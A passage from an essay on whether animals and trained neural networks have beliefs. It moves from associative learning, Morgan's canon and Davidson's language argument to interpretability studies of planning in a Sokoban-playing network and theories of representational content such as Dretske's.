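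One of Allen and Bekoff's two broader objections was that experiments cannot test a single belief in isolation, because someone who claims that an animal holds the belief can always defend the claim by revising another assumption, such as what the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and say they never meant their criteria as decisive tests. They worry that people find it too easy to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Unless researchers can describe conditions in which they would reject such an explanation, they have no principled reason not to apply it to a sunflower that turns towards the sun.

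The other objection was that an intentional state might affect behaviour without any practical inference. A predator may have a "search image" of its prey, for example, and a bee may have a "cognitive map" of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson accept this possibility but ask how anyone could know that the map was about the landscape *for the bee* unless the bee acted rationally in light of it. Evolution can make behaviour fit an animal's usual environment without giving the animal any reasons, so they look for rational behaviour in arrangements that evolution did not prepare the animal for. This is a good argument about evidence, but it does not show that a state lacks content whenever experimenters cannot detect that content through behaviour.

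### Should association be the default?

Researchers often find that an associative explanation and an intentional one fit the same observations. Many then appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule C. Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894, which forbids psychologists to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. Since associative learning usually counts as lower than reasoning, the canon seems to favor the associative explanation whenever both fit.

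Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, defends associative explanations but rejects this rule. Her main example is an experiment in which Horner and colleagues let six female chimpanzees draw coloured tokens from a bucket. Tokens of one colour earned a piece of banana each for the chooser and a partner in the next enclosure, while tokens of the other colour earned one only for the chooser. The chimpanzees preferred the tokens that fed both, but chose at random when no partner was present. Horner's group took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive to the needs of others.

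But the experimenters had wrapped the banana in noisy paper so that the chooser could hear whether her partner had received any. Heyes points out that each chimpanzee would also have heard paper rustle just before eating her own banana. Through Pavlovian conditioning, she might have come to like the sound, and a token that fed both animals produced it twice. With no partner there was no second rustle, which would explain why she then showed no preference. One test would be to give the partner unwrapped banana in plain view. If the chimpanzees were choosing the sound, their preference should disappear.

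Heyes argues that researchers should always consider an associative explanation. Experimenters have found associative learning in every major group of animals in which they have looked for it, and it also contributes to human judgements about causes. Sophisticated behaviour does not rule it out either. *What can associative learning do for planning?* points out that people readily credit associative learning for the success of game-playing reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward, but tend to dismiss it in animals.

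Association is a serious candidate, but that does not make it the default explanation. Heyes gives three reasons to reject Morgan's canon. First, Morgan assumed that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse, although the philosopher Elliott Sober has shown that Morgan's own account of evolution allows both. Second, evolutionary considerations vary by species. The demands of a large brain may make reasoning unlikely in a small animal, but chimpanzees have large brains and are closely related to humans, who do reason. Third, explanations can be simple in different ways. An associative explanation may involve fewer kinds of process but more repetitions of them, or a greater load on memory. Beckers and colleagues add another difficulty. Psychologists now widely accept that association alone cannot explain human learning, so it is unclear whether it is simpler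 to suppose that other mammals only associate or to have one theory for all mammals.

A weaker version of the canon survives these objections. In *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, Buckner (2011) treats it as the ordinary scientific practice of ruling out alternatives. He uses Sober's definition, on which one mechanism is higher than another if it can produce everything the other can and more. If an animal never shows the extra abilities, even in situations that should bring them out, that is evidence against the higher mechanism. On this reading, an experimenter who has not yet looked for those abilities has no reason to favour either explanation.

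### Can a process be both associative and cognitive?

The canon also depends on the assumption that association and cognition exclude each other. Whether they do depends partly on how associative learning is defined. Heyes notes that theories of associative learning commonly treat the linked representations as traces of sensory stimulation, which cannot be true or false. An animal that had only such traces would have no beliefs. De Houwer, Hughes and Barnes-Holmes (2016) instead define associative learning as the effect of paired events on behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Under their definition, a rat could learn associatively by forming the belief that a tone signals a shock.

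In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner argues that some psychological models meet the usual standards for both association and cognition. His example is backward blocking, in which an animal first learns that cues A and B together bring food, and then that A alone does. Afterwards it responds less to B, as if it had worked out that A was responsible. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this. If A and B each have a strength of 0.5 after the first stage, the second stage raises A to 1 but leaves B at 0.5, because the rule never changes the strength of an absent cue.

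The extended comparator hypothesis does produce this effect. The model stores ordinary associations between events that have occurred together. When B appears, it compares B's association with food to the associations of the cues that have accompanied B, so a strong association between A and food reduces the response to B. By repeating such comparisons, the model also handles a harder case, in which food follows A and X together and X and B together, and then B appears alone without food. A person might reason that X must have brought the food, so A probably did not. The model likewise predicts a weaker response to A, although A and B have never appeared together.

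This model could be a rival to causal reasoning or a description of how an animal reasons. Its associations come only from events occurring together, yet it processes them in a structured way that resembles weighing possible causes. Buckner argues that the model's success on one test cannot settle which it is. That depends on whether animals have a mechanism of this kind and whether the mechanism can also pass the other tests for cognition. If it can, the model describes cognition at a lower level rather than explaining it away.

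Buckner therefore proposes to define cognition by a cluster of properties. He derives eight kinds of flexibility from the tests that comparative psychologists already use for abilities such as inferring causes and navigating by a mental map. A process need not have all eight to be cognitive, but one or two are not enough. He also requires that the properties occur together because a shared mechanism produces them, and he suggests two candidates in the brain. His proposal would explain why researchers can reasonably disagree about a single experiment. But it depends on these abilities actually occurring together in animals. If they occurred in arbitrary combinations, the word "cognition" would not refer to a single kind of process. Because the cluster defines cognition in general, a process could also meet the definition without the particular belief and desire that Heyes and Dickinson require.

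The psychologists J. David Smith and Barbara Church attribute associative and explicit learning to different systems in the brain. They reserve "associative learning" for gradual learning that depends on immediate reinforcement. In explicit learning, a person holds a rule in mind and tests it. Much of their evidence comes from a task in which people sort pictures of boxes that vary in size and dot density. Correct sorting depends on both properties together, in a way that is hard to put into words. With immediate feedback, people gradually learn to do it. When feedback is delayed, many more of them turn to a rule about one property, such as "the big ones are in category B", although no such rule works well. Smith and Church conclude that delay disables the associative system and the explicit one takes over. They connect this to a finding that dopamine, a chemical that signals reward in the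 brain, no longer strengthens the active connections between cells if it arrives more than about two seconds late.

If Smith and Church are right, delaying the reward would show what an animal can do without associative learning. *Exploring explicit learning strategies* (2021), a later review within the same framework, reports explicit learning by humans "and perhaps by monkeys". But *Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews* (2019) argues that Smith and Church considered only the evidence that suits their conclusion. People readily report explicit strategies even when feedback is immediate, and theories that don't assume two learning systems can also explain the sorting task. The boundary between explicit and associative learning is also hard to use for identifying beliefs. A rule that someone can state is a good candidate for a belief, but a rat's knowledge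 of what its lever produces might guide its pressing without being explicit.

### Does belief require language?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that animals without language cannot have beliefs. His main argument, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, is that having a belief requires the concept of belief, and that this concept requires language.

Davidson supports the claim about concepts by appealing to surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find none, you are surprised. He says this surprise involves recognising that your earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of a belief. He then argues that anyone who understands that beliefs can be false must have the idea of an objective world, which beliefs may fail to match. He thinks a creature can get this idea only by comparing its own beliefs with those of others, and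 that it needs language to attribute beliefs to others.

Peter Carruthers replies that surprise requires much less. A creature only needs a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in the pocket" and "there is no coin in the pocket", then makes the creature alert and directs its attention. Neither content is about a belief. Kamin's rats suggest that such a mechanism could be very basic, since the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule is the difference between the expected shock and the actual one, and the rule doesn't represent the expectation as a belief. Because a mechanism this basic could produce surprise, surprise is not good evidence that an animal *has* beliefs.

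Robert Lurz questions Davidson's claim that having the concept of belief requires language. He argues that Davidson shows at most that nobody is justified in attributing particular beliefs to a creature that cannot speak. People make such attributions all the time, justified or not, so an animal might make them too. Some researchers have suggested that chimpanzees and dolphins do attribute beliefs to others. If this very controversial suggestion is true, these animals may have the concept of belief, as Davidson requires, without having language.

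Davidson also doubted that anyone could say what an animal believes. When a dog barks up a tree after a cat, we might say it believes that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest thing in the yard. He thought only speech could justify such fine distinctions. He added that a belief about a cat requires many general beliefs about cats, which nobody could justifiably attribute to a dog. Critics object that this standard is too strict even for people, since no two people share all their beliefs about cats.

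David Armstrong answers that when we say the dog believes the cat is in the tree, we normally mean to identify the situation its belief is about, not how the dog thinks of it. Others, including Allen and Bekoff, think experiments can reveal something about how an animal thinks of things by testing what it can tell apart. Devaluation experiments provide some of this evidence. The mice with limited training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on a different one, so if they had a belief about what the lever produced, its content was more specific than "food". But such experiments could never match every distinction people draw in words. Someone can believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, and it is hard to imagine anything a mouse could do that would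 reveal such a difference.

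## Does training by reward or prediction limit a network to conditioned responses?

Psychologists need experiments to find out whether a rat presses a lever from habit or because it wants food. Some critics think such experiments are unnecessary for neural networks, because training that only favours certain outputs can give a network nothing more than dispositions to produce those outputs.

### The argument from training

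Critics argue that we have no reason to think training produces beliefs, because it cannot favour them over associations. Gradient descent changes a network's weights only to lower a loss or raise a reward, and both depend only on the network's outputs. Suppose one network answers "France" because it represents Paris as being in France, and another gives exactly the same probabilities because it merely associates the two words. Their losses are equal, so training cannot favour the first network over the second.

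Radical behaviourists, who follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner, count thoughts as behaviour that happens inside the skin, whereas early behaviourists ignored whatever they could not observe. They hold that consequences shape thoughts just as they shape movements. They can treat a neural network's output as overt behaviour, the activity of its hidden layers as covert behaviour, a prompt as a set of stimuli that elicits learned responses, and gradient descent as the counterpart of the Law of Effect. When a language model writes, each token becomes part of the text that prompts the next one, much as one movement in a practised routine sets off the next. Behaviourists can explain original sentences as new combinations of learned elements, and can even accept that large networks follow abstract rules, since a rule may reduce error more efficiently than a list of cases. They see no need to mention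 beliefs when explaining either networks or people.

The comparison with the Law of Effect fits training by reward better than training by prediction. Thorndike's cat had to lift the lever before the open door could strengthen that response. Training by prediction can make a language model more likely to answer "France" even if it has never produced that answer, because the loss compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next in the text.

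A history of training does not by itself predict what a learner will do when conditions change. Two rats may have earned the same pellets by pressing the same lever, yet one stops pressing when the pellets become disgusting and the other continues. To explain the difference, we need to know what each rat learned. A behaviourist can call what they learned covert behaviour, but that leaves open whether it represents anything.

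### Shanahan's version for language models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) applied an early version of the argument to language models. He wrote that a "bare-bones" model, the trained network without the chat system around it, has no real knowledge because fundamentally it only predicts sequences.

Shanahan argues that when someone gives a language model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" is after the start of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was destroyed. A human reader sees a fact about the world, a line from a rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the model does the same thing in all three cases. Shanahan concludes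 that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

Shanahan also considers the objection that training might have produced internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He replies that no such mechanism could be sensitive to truth by itself, because the model has nothing outside its text to check its words against. The model can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks Wikipedia literally believes anything. This reply no longer depends on the training objective, so it would apply equally to a model that learned from text in some other way, and it might not apply to a predictor connected to the world. He allows that a larger system built around a language model could in principle have beliefs.

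In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that readers were wrong to take his earlier paper as reductionist. He had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as". But he still thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which is completely passive.

### Does the goal determine the means?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a training goal does not determine how a system meets it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies because she needs them to make a profit. Similarly, a network may need to track what is true to predict text. For example, a text might say that a train left at 9:40, took two hours and 35 minutes, and arrived at 12:15. No stored list could cover every sentence of this kind, so a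 network that calculates the arrival time will predict better than one that only remembers pairs of words.

This example also weakens the point about equal losses. Two networks with identical outputs get the same loss, but a network has a limited number of weights, and a general procedure may need fewer of them than a long list of answers. Training could therefore favour the procedure even though the loss measures only outputs.

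Training by prediction favours anticipating what people write, whether or not it is true. Where most writers repeat a mistake, a network that repeats it too will predict better than one that corrects it. The best predictor might represent both the fact and who tends to get it wrong, or it might represent only what people say. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model need not have beliefs, and consider whether one does to be a largely empirical question.

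Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, divide arguments of this type into two groups. Those in one group are meant to show that mental states are superfluous because training or mechanism already explains the behaviour. These arguments work only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. "Next-token prediction" describes many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic, so a network could get better at prediction by learning to do either. Describing a network's mechanism doesn't rule out beliefs either, unless describing brain chemistry also shows that people have none. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a strict enough critic could deny even that these models predict words, and say that they only do linear algebra.

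Other arguments would rule out mental states altogether. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that these systems produce text without any model of the world or of the reader, because their training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The lack of a listener may matter for communicative intent, but it is not clear why a network would need one to learn how cities or train times are related. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that a network must fail to represent the world because it was trained on words.

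The argument from training does succeed against some evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that if a model's training text contains many reports of conscious experience, this plausibly explains why the model produces them. Similarly, people often write "I believe", so when a model writes "I believe that Paris is in France", the phrase alone is weak evidence that the model has the belief.

### Is training like evolution?

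Levinstein and Herrmann support their reply by appealing to evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, yet it has produced animals with beliefs, apparently because true beliefs help them act successfully. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing.

An ordinary training run doesn't meet the conditions for natural selection, although *LLM Language Learning as Evolution* proposes that we give up talk of learning and treat a language model's training as a very fast Darwinian process. *The Selfish Machine* lists three conditions, taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, some variants must do better than others, and offspring must inherit the differences. Such a run has one network, with no population and no offspring. Gradient descent also calculates from the error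 how to change each weight, rather than trying out variants and keeping the best. The three conditions fit the AI industry better, since developers copy successful designs and abandon others.

Levinstein and Herrmann need only a weaker claim than that training is Darwinian, though. They need a process that evaluates results to be able to produce internal mechanisms that its criterion for success doesn't specify. Gradient descent can do this. In the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained, it produced a general mechanism for tracing variables through short programs. Direct evidence like this from networks makes the comparison with evolution almost unnecessary.

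Evolution doesn't always produce beliefs, and training may not either. Sunflowers evolved to turn towards the sun without having beliefs about it. Levinstein and Herrmann cite models of situations in which selection gives no advantage to accurate beliefs, and of others in which it favours organisms that don't form beliefs at all. If every mushroom in a forest were poisonous, for example, an animal that avoided them all would do better than one that spent time learning about each kind. A network may likewise gain nothing from modelling its situation if a fixed response always works in training. Whether training produces more than conditioned responses should therefore depend on the task and the network.

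### When an outcome loses its value

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. A model-free learner stores how much reward each action has brought. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, and works out the action's value when it has to choose. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) illustrates the difference with a two-lever devaluation experiment.

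Suppose the left lever delivers cherry pellets and the right lever delivers banana pellets, each worth 1 to the learner. A simple model-free learner updates the value of a lever after each press:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

After long training, both values are close to 1. The experimenter feeds the learner cherry pellets away from the levers and then makes it ill, so that a cherry pellet is worth −1. The experimenter then tests both levers without delivering any food.

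| | Stored about the left lever | Stored about the right lever | Choice in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | value 1 | value 1 | no preference |
| Model-based | leads to cherry (now −1) | leads to banana (still 1) | right lever |

The model-free learner has no record of which food gave the left lever its value, so the illness doesn't change that value. To lower it, the learner would have to press the lever and get the bad pellet. With α at 0.2, one such press would lower the value only from 1 to 0.6. The model-based learner adapts at once, but it needs more computation before each choice.

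The two kinds of learner are harder to tell apart in a familiar task. Akam and colleagues simulated one in which action A usually leads to state a and action B to state b, but one time in five each action leads to the other state. One state gives a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these rates swap from time to time. Suppose a learner chooses A, lands in b by chance and gets a reward. A model-based learner should now choose B, because B usually leads to b. A simple model-free learner should repeat A, because a reward followed it.

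But a model-free learner can also treat the last trial as a cue. With enough practice, it may learn the fixed response "after a reward in b, choose B", and it will then choose as if it had worked out where B leads. Akam and colleagues found that standard analyses would classify such a learner as model-based. Critics of belief attributions can therefore reasonably worry that a clever-looking choice may be a habit with a complicated trigger. Looking inside the learner is one way to address this worry.

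### Can a reinforcement learner act for reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. Butlin thinks we may reasonably say that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead also act for reasons. This view is attractive, since such a learner selects an action because of what it predicts the action will lead to and how good that outcome would be. This prediction and evaluation are close to the belief and desire that Heyes and Dickinson look for in a rat.

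Butlin argues that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that produces goals, and that supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct answers, is not. This fits the common view that spam filters and image classifiers are not agents. Predicting the next word resembles supervised learning because the text supplies the correct answer. On this account, a language model would presumably need another source of goals, such as later training by reward. Even without goals, it might still represent facts.

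Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that intention doesn't require planning. A trained model-free agent just looks up an action for its current situation, but people also do many things intentionally without deliberating. An experienced driver changes gear on purpose without working out why. They use a legal definition under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

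This definition doesn't mention planning, but it does require a belief about what the action will bring about. The driver has such a belief, and would stop changing gear if the lever came off. The model-free learner in the example has only the number 1 for the left lever, and that number doesn't specify any outcome. If that is all it has, it doesn't satisfy the definition.

However, a system trained by a model-free method may have learned more than a list of values. "Model-free" means that its designers did not build in a model of the environment or a procedure for searching with one. The term doesn't cover what a large network has developed on its own.

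### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and ran through all of them three times before each move. It learned from reward alone, during 250 million moves of play.

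Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design solve more puzzles if they get extra time before moving. Planning might explain this, but so might a collection of good rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and which way. Both did far better than probes that received only the picture of the board, so the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own future moves.

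When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles, a longer route that worked replaced an obvious but impossible one. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, as one would expect if the network was improving a plan. However, the evidence that it evaluates plans consists largely of selected examples.

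Finally, they edited the plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. A trained probe has a vector w for each of its possible answers, such as "up" or "never". Adding this vector to a square's activations g makes the network represent that answer more strongly:

new g = g + w

The researchers added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. They tested each type of edit on 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

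| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push a network off its usual route. But the real edits worked much more often, and the network went on to complete the puzzle. This is hard to explain if the network has only separate responses to separate boards. Early in training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

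### How strong is the evidence for planning?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found plans in a network of the same design. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. But they criticise Bush and colleagues for testing edits on handmade toy puzzles, most of which require little long-term planning, and for editing imprecisely, by adding a fixed vector regardless of how strongly the network already represents that direction. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raised the chosen direction to a set level and cancelled the others. They report that they needed this method to get effects on hard puzzles.

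Even then, the effects were weaker in hard puzzles. Across 24,000 test cases, editing the direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82 per cent when the researchers counted a case as a success if they could steer the box in any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end. Editing the player's own route worked only 7 per cent of the time, although similar edits had succeeded in over 90 per cent of the toy puzzles. This suggests that the plan mainly concerns the boxes, and that the player's steps follow from it. When the edits stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan. It may have re-evaluated its options, or the edits may have left information about the old plan intact on other squares.

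The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, even though every step slightly reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they made the network wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced many of the circles with waiting. So the circling seems to give the network time to improve its plan, and training by reward apparently produced this behavior too.

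The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its planning resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it generates several plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. They found no sign that the network holds competing plans at the same time or represents the value of each, though they have low confidence in this result. The disagreement matters for Butlin's account, on which agents that search ahead with a model act for reasons. If the network only improves a single plan by rules of thumb, it is less clear that the network acts for reasons on this account.

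Either way, the network has an internal state that corresponds to future events and guides its actions, although its designers trained it only to get reward. This refutes the claim that such training can produce only direct responses to the current board. However, the experiments do not test whether the network has a desire. Getting boxes onto targets remained equally valuable throughout, so we can't tell from them whether the plan would change if that outcome lost its value.

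### "Beliefs" about hidden states

A network can also develop useful internal states without taking any actions. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, give the example of a dog whose owner picks up the leash before a walk, but also to get the car keys he keeps underneath it, so the dog cannot be sure that a walk is coming. The owner's intention is a hidden state, which the dog can only estimate.

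In this field, a "belief" is a probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far. Suppose a walk is as likely as not, and the owner always picks up the leash before a walk but on only a quarter of other occasions. Once he picks it up, the probability of a walk is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

Hennig and colleagues modelled an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and usually got a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, no drink came on 10 per cent of trials. Just after the odour, the probability that a drink will come is 0.9. After two seconds without one, when about half of the drinks would already have come, the probability falls to about 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1), or 0.82. An ideal observer would keep updating this estimate during the wait.

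The researchers trained small recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, to predict future reward. Nothing in the training asked for probabilities of hidden states. The training signal was the error δ in the network's estimate V of future reward:

δ = reward + γ × V(next moment) − V(now)

This error resembles the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it also includes the later reward that the network predicts, which is discounted by γ because it is further away. The trained networks' errors closely matched those of a model that computed the ideal probabilities explicitly, and showed the same pattern as dopamine activity recorded in mice.

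The researchers then tried to read the ideal probabilities from the networks' activations. In 12 networks trained on the version with missing drinks, a linear readout explained 67 per cent of the variance in these probabilities on average, up from 41 per cent before training. When the drink always came, the figures were 61 per cent after training and 38 per cent before. The networks were trained only to predict a single number, the expected reward, but they came to encode information about 25 hidden states.

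However, smaller networks could predict reward well with internal states that resembled the ideal probabilities less closely. Even some untrained networks, with only a readout fitted to their activity, predicted reward accurately, though their activity did not change over time as the ideal probabilities do. Networks that meet the same objective equally well can therefore have very different internal states, as we would expect from Levinstein and Herrmann's reply.

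This kind of "belief" falls short of what philosophers mean by belief. A probability of 0.8 that a walk is coming could be too high or too low, so it seems to be about something and open to error. But the fact that researchers can read a probability from a network's activity does not show that the network itself represents it. These networks also used the estimate only to predict reward. They had no desires to combine it with and no actions for it to guide, whereas a dog that believed a walk was coming could also act on that belief by waiting at the door.

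## When does a learned internal state represent something?

Hennig and colleagues could read the probability of a drink from a network's activations, but people can also read a tree's history from its rings without supposing that the tree represents anything. An unusually wide fifth ring shows that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, if the tree lived in a dry place, that the year was wet. Philosophers say that the ring *indicates* growth and rain, meaning that it is reliably correlated with them.

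Indication is too weak to give a state representational content, because it leaves no room for error. Smoke indicates fire, but if a smoke machine fills a theatre, someone in the audience may wrongly believe that the building is burning, while the smoke itself isn't wrong about anything. Indication is also less specific than content. A wide tree ring indicates both growth and rain, whereas a person can believe that a tree grew well without believing anything about the weather.

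### How conditioning could create content

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) tries to explain representation in terms of indication, and its main example is a conditioned rat. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the account with a garage door. Suppose a friend connects a thermostat to the door's motor, and the door opens on a warm afternoon. The triggering cause is the event that started the process. In this case, the warmth bent a metal strip, which closed a circuit and turned on the motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the strip controls the door rather than, say, the doorbell. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, which nobody could discover by tracing the circuit.

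Dretske applies the distinction to a rat in a box with a light and a lever:

1. When the light comes on, some state of the rat's brain, C, indicates that it is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the lever.
2. Pressing brings food only while the light is on. Sooner or later the rat happens to press at the right time and gets food.
3. As this is repeated, C comes to cause pressing. Brain states that do not indicate the light gain no such control.
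4. C now controls pressing *because* it indicates the light. Dretske concludes that C has acquired the function of indicating the light, and so represents the light as being on.

The light is the triggering cause of each press, while the fact that C indicates the light is part of the structuring cause. What C indicates therefore helps explain what the rat does.

Functions allow for error because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. If a fault in the rat's visual system triggers C in the dark, C still has the function of indicating the light, so it misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske regards states like C as simple beliefs. He borrows Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that beliefs are maps "by means of which we steer".

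If Dretske is right, conditioning can create content, so showing that conditioning produced a state doesn't show that the state lacks content. Lockery and Stich extend the account to Pavlovian conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons each respond to touch on one part of the siphon. If experimenters pair the activity of one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron comes to produce a stronger withdrawal, but an unpaired neuron does not. The neuron gains this influence because of what it indicates, so on Dretske's account even a sea slug can acquire a state that represents a touch in a particular place.

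Such content is very limited, however, because C represents only the light, not the food or the effect of pressing the lever. A rat that pressed purely from habit, and kept pressing after the pellets had become disgusting, could still have C. Dretske's account therefore gives no reason to think the rat meets Heyes and Dickinson's criterion for intentional action.

### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

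Lockery and Stich object that content of this kind lacks the precision of human beliefs, which can differ even when they are about the same person. People can also have beliefs about things they can't recognise. A man may believe his wife's ring contains a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes.

Even the content of the rat's internal state, C, is hard to specify. In an example from *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990), the experimenter turns on the light with a switch that also connects the lever to the food dispenser. C then indicates that the light is on, that someone has closed the switch, and that pressing the lever will produce food. Stich sees no principled way to decide which of these facts C has the function of indicating.

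Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, discusses a bird that has learned to catch flies. Suppose a certain brain state makes the bird snap, and that small dark moving things set off this state 100 times while the bird was learning. Ninety of them were flies, eight were edible beetles and two were specks of ash. The state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and each choice implies a different view of when the bird is mistaken:

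| What sets off the state | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A speck of ash | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

Buckner argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. Dretske's early work required a perfect correlation between a state and what it indicates. The bird's state would then mean "small dark moving thing", because only this was present all 100 times. But then the bird would have made no mistake when it snapped at the ash, and could have made none while it was learning. Dretske's later work seems to allow weaker correlations. Food was present 98 per cent of the time and flies 90 per cent, so the state would indicate food, flies and small dark moving things, and we would still have to choose which of these it means.

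Dretske answers that a state represents whichever of these conditions explains why the state gained control of behaviour. In the bird's case this seems to favour "food", since only food rewarded the snapping. But Lockery and Stich think the answer has strange results elsewhere. Suppose a rat gets food on only some of the occasions when it presses with the light on. Only the flashes that went with food helped to train the rat, so its internal state C should represent just those flashes. Yet the rat can't tell them from the others, and it seems more natural to say it learned about the light. If C instead represents whatever sets it off, it can never misrepresent anything.

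### Two replies

One reply is that a state represents only the features it responds to. According to Karen Neander, whose view Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, toads evolved perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things because this helped them catch flies. The states therefore represent small, dark, moving things. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. This seems plausible for toads but would be a poor model for human concepts, since a person who takes a raisin for a fly has made a mistake.

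Buckner instead argues that a learned state represents whatever it would tend to indicate better as the learner corrects its errors. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell tigers from cats, so her past abilities cannot explain why this was a mistake. But children who make such mistakes reliably learn to correct them, so Buckner concludes that her state already represented cats. By contrast, a frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no state with content as specific as "fly".

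This suggests testing whether the bird learns to ignore ash but continues to take beetles. If it does, its state is becoming a better indicator of food, so "food" is a better interpretation than "fly". If it never learns to ignore ash, we have no reason to interpret the state as more than "small dark moving thing".

Buckner and his colleagues applied similar reasoning to ravens, which hide food differently when another raven is watching. Sceptics suggest that ravens represent only the other bird's line of gaze, and not that it can *see* them. In a 2016 experiment, ravens first learned to look through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. Later they hid food themselves while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if something were watching them, although there was no gaze to respond to. If a state can come to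 respond to a new cue of this kind, it is better interpreted as representing "seeing" than "line of gaze".

Oddly, though, Buckner's theory implies that two birds with identical brains and histories could have states with different contents if they lived in different forests, because the likely corrections depend on the environment as well as on the animal.

### Do language models meet the conditions?

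Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the activations of language models satisfy the main theories of content. Informational theories require a state to carry information about the world, for example by making some fact about it more probable. This condition is weak enough that tree rings meet it, and language models meet it easily because probes can recover many facts from their activations.

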